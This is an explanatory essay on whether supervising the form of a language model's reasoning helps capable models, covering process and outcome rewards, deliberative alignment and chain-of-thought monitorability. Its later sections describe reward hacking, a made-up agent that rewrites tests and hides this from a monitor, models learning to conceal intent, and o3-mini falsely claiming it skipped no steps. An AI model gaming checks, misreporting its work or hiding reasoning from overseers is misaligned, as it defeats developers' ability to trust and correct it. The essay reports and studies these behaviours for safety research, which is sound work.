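# Does supervising the form of reasoning help or hinder models that already reason well?

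## What it means to supervise the form of reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, basing each piece on what came before. Given a hard question, it can write out some working before answering. Researchers call this working the chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the network design behind nearly all leading models limits how much step-by-step computation they can do per piece of text, so on long problems they have to use the written text as working memory. A person or another model can also read and check this text.

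Developers therefore have two reasons to care how a model writes out its reasoning, and several tools for changing it. People disagree about whether developers should use those tools on a model that already solves the problems. Research on teaching gives one reason for doubt, since guidance that helps novices can stop helping, or do harm, as they gain knowledge. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

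### Training by reward

Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text, which produces a "base model". They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples so that its output resembles them. In reinforcement learning, the model has no examples to copy. It produces attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as "rewarding" desirable outputs and "penalising" undesirable ones. A reasoning model is one trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models.

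One common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is simple enough to follow by hand. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the recipe the Chinese company used. For each question the model writes a group of solutions, sixteen in DeepSeek's case, and a program scores each one. Training then computes an "advantage" for every solution:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

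Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage depends only on differences in reward within the group, so a question has no effect on the model if all sixteen solutions earn the same reward. With rewards for correct answers and for following a minimal layout, this procedure raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a secondary-school mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

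### Answers, steps and form

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result, while a process reward scores the steps of the reasoning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a process reward to a teacher telling a pupil that the logic broke at line 3. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and a second model, called a process reward model, learned to score steps from these labels. It scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a single bad step was enough to give the solution a low score.

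Form supervision is any prompt, example or reward that dictates how a model writes or orders its reasoning, whether or not the steps are correct. It can dictate the language, as when DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the target language. It can also dictate length. The format reward in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) requires at least 100 characters of reasoning. *Mental-R1* (2026), on mental health assessment, requires a set of named reasoning stages in a fixed order, each appearing exactly once and containing some text. Form supervision can also dictate layout, such as numbered steps, or persona, such as a conversational first-person voice.

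Writers often don't distinguish between supervising the steps of reasoning and supervising its form. Korbak and colleagues, for example, use "process supervision" for training that makes a chain of thought shorter, makes its steps valid, or makes it keep to a style. These are different demands, and a chain of thought can meet one without meeting the others.

Suppose a model is asked to simplify the fraction 16/64, and the required form is numbered steps followed by a line that begins "Answer". Each reward below is either 1 or 0.

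| Solution | What the model writes | Outcome reward | Step reward | Form reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered and sound | Step 1: 16 divides both numbers. Step 2: 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4. Answer: 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One line and sound | Four sixteens make 64, so it is 1/4. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Numbered, with a slip | Step 1: 16 divides both numbers. Step 2: 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 6. Answer: 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
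| Numbered, sixes crossed out | Step 1: There is a 6 above the line and a 6 below it. Step 2: Cross out both, leaving 1 and 4. Answer: 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Crossing out the sixes happens to work here, but the same trick turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong. An outcome reward gives this solution the same score as the two sound ones. A form reward marks down only one solution, and that solution is sound. The step and form columns agree on only one of the four rows.

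Lucky solutions of this sort are common. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, call a solution a "flawed positive" if its answer is right but at least one of its steps is logically invalid. They had one model judge three other models' solutions with correct answers to a set of mathematics problems, and it found flaws in 20% to 40% of them. This figure is rough because it depends on the judge, and some of the judges they tested flagged trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses the term "Miracle Steps" for the most extreme cases, in which the answer appears without a valid derivation.

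Developers usually add a form reward to an outcome reward, so the effect depends on how they weight the two. DeepSeek-AI gave accuracy and format equal weight, though its format required only markers around the reasoning. If the stricter form in the table were given equal weight with the outcome, the four solutions would receive rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 2, in order, and advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training would then discourage the sound one-line solution as strongly as the one with the wrong answer, and reinforce the solution that crosses out the sixes as strongly as the sound, numbered one.

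*Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) gives the format less weight, with 0.9 for the answer and 0.1 for the format. The advantages then become roughly +0.66, +0.40, −1.72 and +0.66. The one-line solution now has a positive advantage, but a smaller one than the crossed-out sixes. *Mental-R1* states the general condition that a correct answer in the wrong form outranks a wrong answer in the right form only if the answer carries more weight than the format.

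The pressure can also fade by itself. Once every solution in a group has the required form, they all get the same form reward, so it cancels out of the advantage. Rewarding a layout that the model learns quickly therefore affects training mostly at the start. The effect lasts longer when the model keeps drifting away from the required form, as it can with language. In DeepSeek-AI's comparison, the chain of thought mixed languages more and more as training went on without a language reward.

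A model rewarded only for form can produce well-formed output and still get most answers wrong. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a small base model, with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on grade-school word problems. When only the format was rewarded, the output was well-formed 97% of the time. Accuracy reached 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in another, compared with 18.3% before training and 44.4% in a run rewarded for correct answers. Format also barely helped identify good solutions. Choosing among 32 attempts by format gave 21.3% accuracy, while choosing at random gave 20.9%. Because the model was weak at these problems before training, the experiment provides little evidence about models that have already mastered the task.

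### Why the line between steps and form blurs

The table's distinctions are less clean in practice. To score steps, a program has to locate where each one begins and ends, which requires some form. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their model to put each step on its own line, intending to teach the layout and no new skill. *StructReward* (2026) goes further, with numbered steps and a boxed result in each, and explains that the format is "not treated as evidence of reasoning quality". The format is meant to let the scoring program find the values it has to compare.

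Judgements of validity also involve form. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs a judging model to assess the validity of the reasoning and "not writing style", but the same instructions list skipping intermediate steps as a flaw, so a strict judge could fail the one-line solution. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, rewarding sound derivations reduced Miracle Steps from 175 to 50 and also made the solutions longer.

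Even an outcome reward supervises form a little, because the grading program has to locate the answer. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a model may solve a problem correctly and lose the mark for formatting the answer differently. Almost all training therefore involves some supervision of form, and the useful distinction is how far it extends. Requiring a box around the answer doesn't constrain how the model reaches it. The dispute is over requirements that do constrain the reasoning, such as a fixed sequence of stages or a particular language.

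### Where form enters

Developers and users can impose form at four points.

- **An instruction in the prompt.** *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* appends the same request to every training question: reason in "an internal monologue" between two markers, then box the answer. Models do not always comply. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, asked a model with 32 billion parameters to reason in a specified language, and on AIME questions it did so 46% of the time. When they wrote the opening words of its reasoning for it, in that language, the rate rose to 98%.
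- **Examples in the prompt.** A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples, meaning problems shown with their full solutions. Given only a description of the form, Hou's model produced well-formed output 62.6% of the time and correct answers 0.08% of the time. Three worked examples raised those figures to 94.2% and 18.3%. An example demonstrates the method along with the layout, though, so form alone cannot take the credit for the gain.
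- **Fine-tuning on model solutions.** Here the developer trains the model to imitate solutions that already have the desired form. "Supervised fine-tuning teaches form", as Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, puts it. DeepSeek-AI began the training of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, with thousands of examples in a conversational style. *StructReward* used 5,000 solutions with numbered steps.
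- **A reward during reinforcement learning.** The model finds its own way to satisfy the scoring program, as in the calculations above.

A prompt affects only the conversation that contains it, and the user can delete it, whereas fine-tuning and rewards change the model itself. Evidence about one of these methods may not apply to another, and developers often combine them. DeepSeek-AI, for instance, used the language reward after its conversational examples.

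### Two meanings of "help"

A method can help by making a model more reliable, so that it gets more answers right, or by making its reasoning more legible, so that a person or another model can follow and check it. A method may bring one of these benefits without the other.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's contest score rose fivefold, but its chain of thought was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-AI then introduced a reward for consistent language. In a test on a smaller model, the reward kept the language consistent and made the text more readable. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, and coding scores fell slightly.

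Qi and colleagues found a steeper trade-off. Their 32-billion-parameter model went from 46% to 98% compliance on the AIME questions, but its accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. Reasoning in Thai may be worth some lost accuracy to a user who reads only Thai and can't check reasoning in English, but it doesn't help a user who wants only the answer. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found a similar trade-off. The strictest method it compared had near-total compliance and the worst accuracy, though in languages with plentiful training data, scores typically stayed within one or two points of the baseline.

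An overseer needs reasoning to be faithful and monitorable as well as legible. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer, and a readable chain of thought can lack it. Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from what they can observe, which here is the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues warn that training aimed directly at the chain of thought might make it less faithful, but allow that such training could also lead models to reason in safer ways.

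### What counts as already reasoning well

Here, a model already reasons well if it has high accuracy on the task in question without guidance. General ability is a poor measure of this because the same model can be expert at one task and weak at another. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but 30.1% on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the international report, also describes systems that excel in complex settings but fail at simple tasks such as counting objects.

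Difficulty also matters within a single subject. The model that lost nine points on the AIME questions went from 70.2% to 71.7% on grade-school mathematics when Qi and colleagues steered the language it reasoned in. But the model was already reasoning in the requested language on 94% of these easier problems, so steering could change little, and the result may not mean that skill protects a model from the harm of a prescribed form. A fair test would use a task the model does well and a form it would not adopt unprompted. It would also use a grader that accepts a correct answer in any layout, since otherwise the accuracy score partly measures compliance with the form.

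## The case for prescribing how a model reasons

A model can be highly accurate without guidance and still reason badly. People who want developers to prescribe how models reason worry that the accuracy hides this. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method fails on most other fractions. A model that learns only from answers may pick up shortcuts like this and fail on problems unlike those it has seen.

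Also, overseers can check only the reasoning they can follow. A program can test the answers to many mathematics and coding problems, but most other work has no answer key. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that human checking becomes more expensive as chains of thought grow longer. On tasks at or beyond expert difficulty, the checkers may need a model's help to find errors.

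Some duties concern how a task is done. A pharmacist who dispenses a drug without checking for interactions has failed in a duty even if the patient is unharmed. A developer may likewise want a model to consult a rule before it acts, whatever the result.

### Right answers with wrong steps

The worry about bad reasoning behind right answers has some experimental support. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. They limited trace error to right answers because a program can easily filter out wrong ones, while bad reasoning behind a right answer goes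 unnoticed.

Uesato and colleagues trained one version of the model to imitate human-written solutions, which they count as process supervision. They prompted another version with five worked examples, had it generate 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained it on those that reached the right answer. The two versions had similar final-answer error, but the second made more mistakes in its steps. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly answered that he uses 12 masks every two days.

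The researchers also trained reward models to score solutions. An outcome-supervised reward model is trained on labels that record only whether the final answer was right. For the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and every step from that point on counted as incorrect. The researchers could use either model to select among 96 attempts at a test problem or to guide further training.

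| What the model learned from | How the final solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
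| Its own solutions that the outcome-supervised reward model ranked highest | Outcome-supervised reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The last row complicates the case for supervising steps. Apart from the five examples in its prompt, that model was given no human solutions or step labels, yet its trace error was only 5.5%. The outcome-supervised reward model had evidently learned to check steps, since its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer independently. They caution that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step is less likely to spoil the result.

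The trace figures are also noisy, because they come from 200 problems per model and the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% in the second row becomes 7.9% if both annotators must find a mistake and 31.7% if one is enough. For the model that imitated human solutions, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap considerably.

More importantly, sound steps did not improve transfer to new problems. On pre-algebra problems from a different collection, every model got between 60% and 70% wrong, with no noticeable pattern by type of supervision. Sound steps may have helped when the system could decline the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident. Final-answer error then fell about fivefold for the model that imitated human solutions, to 2.7% with the process reward model, but only threefold for the model that learned from right answers. One possible reason is that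 a reward model's confidence is more accurate when the steps are reliable.

### Ranking solutions by their steps

A year later, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their labellers judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers mostly showed them "convincing" wrong solutions, which the current process reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because a reward model learns little from obvious errors. Labellers stopped at the first incorrect step, so the only information the step labels added to the outcome label was the location of the first mistake in incorrect solutions.

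The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying its probabilities for each step, so ten steps at 0.98 score about 0.82, while nine at 0.99 and one at 0.30 score about 0.27. As a side effect, dividing the same working into more steps lowers the score if the estimate for each step stays the same. Twenty steps at 0.98 score only about 0.67.

To test the reward models, Lightman and colleagues had one fixed model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Each reward model picked the solution it scored highest, and a program checked the final answer. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-supervised reward model. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, reached 69.6%. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

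The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so this comparison alone can't show that step labels made the difference. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the kind of label. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Ordinary outcome labels were weaker partly because the answer check marked solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning as correct. When the large reward model supplied the outcome labels and caught these cases, the outcome-supervised models improved, but they still did worse than the models trained on step labels.

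This study gives better support to the argument about new problems. On recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics competition exams, the process reward model picked correct solutions 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for majority voting. On the calculus exam, the outcome-supervised model scored 68.9%, below majority voting at 80.0%, while the process reward model scored 86.7%. The researchers deliberately kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed rather than training it against either reward model. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model that evaluates steps can transfer to new material, but it doesn't test whether a model trained against it will reason better on new problems.

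The model that wrote the solutions was not an expert at the task either, since its majority vote was wrong on three problems in ten. DeepSeek-R1 later scored 97.3% on the same 500 problems, which leaves a process reward model very little room to improve its answers.

### From correct steps to a prescribed style

Both studies rewarded or selected for correct steps, so they only indirectly support prescribing a style. Neither study compared numbered steps with continuous prose, or one order of reasoning with another, while holding correctness constant.

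The methods did supervise style to some extent. A model that imitates human solutions learns their wording and layout as well as their logic, so either the style or the logic could have contributed to the lower trace error of Uesato and colleagues' imitating model. Lightman and colleagues' labelling instructions required a step to be both correct and easy to verify, which discourages large leaps in reasoning.

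This gives developers a reason to require reasoning that a checker can divide into steps and follow, but little reason to require a particular persona, a fixed length or a set of named stages. Uesato and colleagues make a related point about oversight. Feedback on steps selects for steps that people understand, while feedback on outcomes may select for strategies that nobody can follow if those are the easiest way to score well. But feedback on steps requires somebody who understands the task well enough to judge them. Outcomes can sometimes be judged without that understanding. For example, an engineer can score a chip layout by its area and power consumption without knowing how best to design one.

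Using a process reward model to train the reasoning model also carries a risk that using it only to choose among finished solutions mostly avoids. The process reward model is itself imperfectly trained, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against its scores can learn to exploit its errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises the same concern and proposes checking steps with programs instead, which is possible only for steps with properties a program can test.

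### Teaching a model to consult a written policy

The case for supervising the process is probably stronger outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues note that a wrong step in a mathematics problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also encourages sound steps. In other domains, bad behaviour can increase the reward. For example, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might get a higher reward by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rated each action separately, the changes it later caused in users' preferences would not increase its reward.

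Deliberative alignment is a real case of a prescribed procedure. OpenAI developed it for its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1, to make them recall and apply a written safety policy before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a summary of research by Melody Guan and colleagues, describes the training:

1. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
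2. It then gives a model requests together with the relevant policy text, which goes into the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message). The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A judging model with access to the policy scores these examples, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
3. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, chains of thought and answers. Because the policy is no longer in front of it, the model has to learn both what the policy contains and how to reason about it.
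4. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, with rewards from the same judging model.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a payment method that the police can't trace, writing the request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and telling the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and concludes that it should refuse. A model trained only to refuse requests containing certain words might have missed this one.

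OpenAI reports that o1 was better than its earlier model, GPT-4o, at resisting attempts to get around its safety training and at answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The training also generalised well to unfamiliar safety scenarios. These results are evidence that the combination of o1's training and its ability to reason at length before answering works, but they don't isolate the effect of the prescribed procedure, because GPT-4o lacked that ability.

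#### What the judge could see

The judging model receives the chain of thought when it selects examples for fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the final stage, it receives only the prompt and the final response, according to BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety. Penalising "bad thoughts" could teach the model being trained to leave them out of its chain of thought while still acting badly.

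Deliberative alignment uses examples to teach the model a reasoning procedure, then rewards the model for its answers. The rewards still affect the reasoning, since training can reinforce whatever chain of thought came before a high-scoring answer. But the judge can't distinguish an answer that came from consulting the policy from an equally good one that didn't. This design is sensible if consulting the policy matters only because it produces better answers, but the reward stage can't enforce consultation as a duty in itself.

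Halstead and Westover argue that this arrangement could reward false claims about procedure. They asked o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, to work through a short factorisation program by hand without skipping any steps, then say whether it had skipped any. The number was 6,340,427, which is 1861 × 3407. The model consistently found no factors and frequently told the user it had skipped nothing, more often when a comment in the program implied that the number was prime. A judge that sees only the response would score a claim of full compliance above an admission of a shortcut, provided the answer looks right. Halstead and Westover offer this as a hypothesis, and a handful of prompts can't establish that the reward stage caused the behaviour. Their example does show that a model's report is poor evidence that it followed a procedure.

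#### Whether the habit lasts

Later training can also weaken the habit. The Decoder describes a follow-up study in which researchers trained a model for safety and then for performance alone. Deceptive actions increased again, and the model referred to the safety policy less often. The choice of training examples may affect how strong the habit is. A forum commenter, williawa, gives rough figures from informal experiments with the method. Unfiltered examples mentioned the relevant policy 80% to 90% of the time, and so did the model trained on them. But if training covered only single exchanges, the rate in longer conversations might fall to 50%, compared with 90% when the examples had been filtered.

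A model that follows the procedure can still behave badly if the policy is poor. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thinks the method is good at helping a well-aligned model avoid mistakes within a written framework, but expects it to make matters worse if the model's aims are wrong to begin with. Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about using deliberative alignment against hidden misbehaviour, raises the possibility that a model is truthful only because it recognises the test.

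### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

Supervising steps used to require many human judgements, so researchers have looked for ways to label steps with less human work. One common method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model continue a partial solution many times and rates the latest step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. This can reward an invalid step that happens to lead to the right answer. If a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, every sensible continuation gives 1/4, so the invalid step would receive the highest rating. Other researchers have used formal verification software to produce the labels.

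Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to judge other models' solutions without supplying any step labels. Under their method, TIPS, the judge reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes a chain of thought, labels each step as valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The judge's step labels don't directly affect the reward, but training reinforces the entire response when the verdict is right, and checking the steps carefully makes a right verdict more likely.

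The researchers tested this on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Training a four-billion-parameter reasoning model on 3,200 solutions raised its score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 with prompting alone, and o1-mini scored 87.9. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues' project scored only 56.5, though it started from a different base model. In the fairest comparison, which used matched data and the same non-reasoning model, the model scored 77.7 with TIPS and 61.7 with Monte Carlo labels.

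Written reasoning was essential to the gain. When the non-reasoning model had to give its labels and verdict without a chain of thought, training improved its step-checking by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points when it could write out its working. Fan and colleagues give a mathematical account of why outcome rewards can have this effect. In words, their inequality is:

information about the steps in the written reasoning ≥ initial uncertainty about the verdict − allowance for wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the verdict that remains once the validity of every step is known

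Suppose the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, as with a fair coin, and the trained judge is wrong 10% of the time, so the allowance is about 0.47 bits. If knowing which steps are valid leaves only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, the written reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If it leaves 0.5 bits, the minimum falls to 0.03 bits, and a judge could reach good verdicts with reasoning that contained almost no information about the steps.

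In mathematics, the validity of the steps nearly determines whether the answer is right. This is less true of agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many turns. An agent may take only reasonable actions and still fail because it never took a necessary one. TIPS produced smaller gains on these tasks. The four-billion-parameter reasoning model found the first error 49.1% of the time, up from 43.7%, and an eight-billion-parameter model got worse on one of the four sets of tasks. This fits Uesato and colleagues' warning that outcome rewards are less likely to produce a sound process outside mathematics.

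Better checking of steps also improved final answers surprisingly little. When choosing among eight solutions to each problem in five mathematics collections, the reasoning model picked a correct one 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after. A perfect judge would have reached 78.1%. The 25-point improvement in finding errors would help an overseer who needs to know where a solution went wrong a lot, but here it would do little for a developer who cares only about answers.

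TIPS weakens the claim that a developer must reward steps to make a model attend to them, at least in mathematics, but the model still needs good reasoning habits at the start. When training began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, verdicts improved quickly, but step-checking peaked early and then deteriorated. The model had apparently learned a shortcut to the verdict. A version that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning improved at both and then held steady. Fan and colleagues recommend starting from models of that kind, which makes their recipe similar to deliberative alignment, in which the model first learns a way of reasoning from examples and later rewards depend only on the result.

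## The case for rewarding results and leaving the reasoning alone

Some developers reward a model for its results and try to keep all training pressure off its reasoning. One argument for this policy is that a model that searches freely may become more capable by finding methods its trainers would not have prescribed. Another is that a chain of thought is useful evidence about a model partly because nobody has trained the model to make it look good.

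A developer could drop process rewards for either reason, but the two arguments start from different premises and lead to different decisions when the reasoning becomes hard to read.

### Letting the model search

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions. DeepSeek-AI skipped that stage for R1-Zero because it expected human reasoning patterns to limit what the model would try. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that a model trained to copy human solutions can't go far beyond them. It adds that these solutions often omit reflection and checking, so they may be poor examples of how to solve a problem.

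R1-Zero's prompt required it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but gave no advice on how to reason. A program compared its mathematics answers with known solutions and ran its code against test cases. Once the model had learned to use the markers, it could increase its reward only by getting more answers right.

Rewarding only accuracy can still teach a model new habits. If a model solves a question once in a hundred attempts, about 15% of groups of sixteen attempts will contain at least one correct solution. When a group contains exactly one, the advantage formula gives that solution +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. Training then strongly reinforces the rare success, along with whatever the model did differently that time. If it succeeded because it went back and checked its algebra, it will check more often, although nobody rewarded checking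 directly.

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 training steps, with 512 solutions per step, or about 5.3 million in total. The model began to verify its work, reconsider earlier reasoning and explore alternative approaches. Its solutions also grew longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common in them. In one example, an intermediate version of the model squared both sides of √(a − √(a + x)) = x twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait", and started again from the original equation.

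### How much R1-Zero discovered

R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can develop useful habits without a stage of training on demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that unconstrained search finds methods people wouldn't have prescribed, because the habits it developed, such as checking its work and trying another approach, are ones teachers already recommend to pupils.

DeepSeek-AI says that the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had seen many examples of written reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Some of the web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In DeepSeek-AI's account, the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. If a model never solves a question, there is no success to reinforce, so the capability argument applies best to models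 that already have some skill.

DeepSeek-AI's later work allows a rough test of whether human examples hold a model back. To make DeepSeek-R1, the company started from the same base model as R1-Zero but fine-tuned it on conversational, human-style examples before any reinforcement learning. The table gives percentage scores for R1-Zero and two early versions of R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the examples | R1 after the examples and reinforcement learning |
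|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 |

The much lower scores in the middle column come from a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-AI blames the small number of examples for its weaker reasoning. The last column is a fairer comparison with R1-Zero. There, the model that started from human-style examples did worse on the two contests and on science, equally well on MATH-500, and much better on programming. The finished DeepSeek-R1 overtook R1-Zero on AIME, with 79.8%, but its 78.8% on the Chinese olympiad was still well below R1-Zero's score.

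Human-style examples may therefore have made the model worse at the hardest mathematics, but other differences could explain the gap. DeepSeek-AI also rewarded the later model for keeping to one language. It doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's solutions late in training, after which performance jumped. The later model didn't get this increase in its first stage of reinforcement learning.

### Why DeepSeek-AI rejected process reward models

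Lightman and colleagues' labellers judged 75,000 solutions, and R1-Zero wrote about seventy times that many. People could hardly mark every step at that scale, so a developer who wants to reward steps needs a program to check them or a trained model to score them.

DeepSeek-AI decided against trained reward models for reasoning tasks. It had observed that they are vulnerable to "reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model being trained learns to get a high score without doing the task well. Developers can retrain the reward model to correct its mistakes, but this takes a lot of computing power and complicates training.

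These reasons apply to any trained reward model, and DeepSeek-AI also rejected trained reward models that score only outcomes. They are therefore reasons to distrust fallible scorers, but little evidence about whether feedback on steps is useful. A program that reliably checked steps would avoid the main problem, though it might still discourage unfamiliar methods. The reasons also don't conflict with the results of Lightman and colleagues, who used their process reward model only to choose among finished solutions.

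The capability argument also depends on a reliable way to check results, which is often unavailable outside mathematics, programming and logic. For general requests, DeepSeek-AI had to use trained reward models. It used rewards based on people's preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. For tasks such as writing, a developer who rewards only results still has to rely on a scorer that the model can exploit.

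### Why an untrained chain of thought is useful evidence

The candour argument doesn't depend on whether free search gives better answers. Korbak and colleagues start from a contrast between ordinary chat models and reasoning models trained on outcomes. When someone asks a chat model to think aloud, its reasoning is part of its output, which developers have trained to look helpful and harmless. A reasoning model's chain of thought affects its reward only through the answer it leads to, so it can contain things that would lower the reward if they appeared in the answer, such as a plan to cheat.

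Models sometimes write such plans down. Korbak and colleagues give the examples "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An automated monitor that reads the chain of thought can flag these passages so that the developer can block or investigate the action.

A made-up example shows why training on these passages could backfire. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 if a program passes its tests. An honest attempt to fix the program succeeds 40% of the time, while rewriting the tests always succeeds.

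| What the agent does | Average reward for results only | Average reward if admitting to cheating costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rewrites the tests and says so in its chain of thought | 1 | 0 |
| Rewrites the tests without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

When an agent can earn reward by cheating, rewarding only results encourages it to cheat but gives it no reason to hide the cheating, so a monitor still has a chance of catching it. If training also penalizes reasoning that reveals the cheating, the agent does best by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI has found that real models can learn to hide their intent in this way.

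The argument has three premises:

1. **The model writes down the reasoning that matters.** Some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing, while on easier ones it may write out its reasoning only from habit. Korbak and colleagues consider the habit less reliable, since a model could learn to override it.
2. **An overseer can understand what the model writes.** Models learn from human text before reinforcement learning begins, and they tend to go on using words in their ordinary senses.
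3. **Training does not reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent.**

Leaving the reasoning alone directly protects only the third premise, and only partly. If a developer rewards final answers for looking good, the effect may spread to the chain of thought, because the same network writes both. If human raters see the chain of thought, their opinion of it may influence how they score answers. Korbak and colleagues also warn that if developers use a monitor to find and fix loopholes in training tasks, the loopholes that survive several rounds of training may be the ones that models exploit without mentioning them.

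### OpenAI's policy

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company has applied this argument since it developed its first reasoning models, by trying to follow a rule of "not supervising the reasoning process". If training rewards only outcomes, it creates no direct incentive to keep bad aims out of the chain of thought. OpenAI can then use the chain of thought to study how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training.

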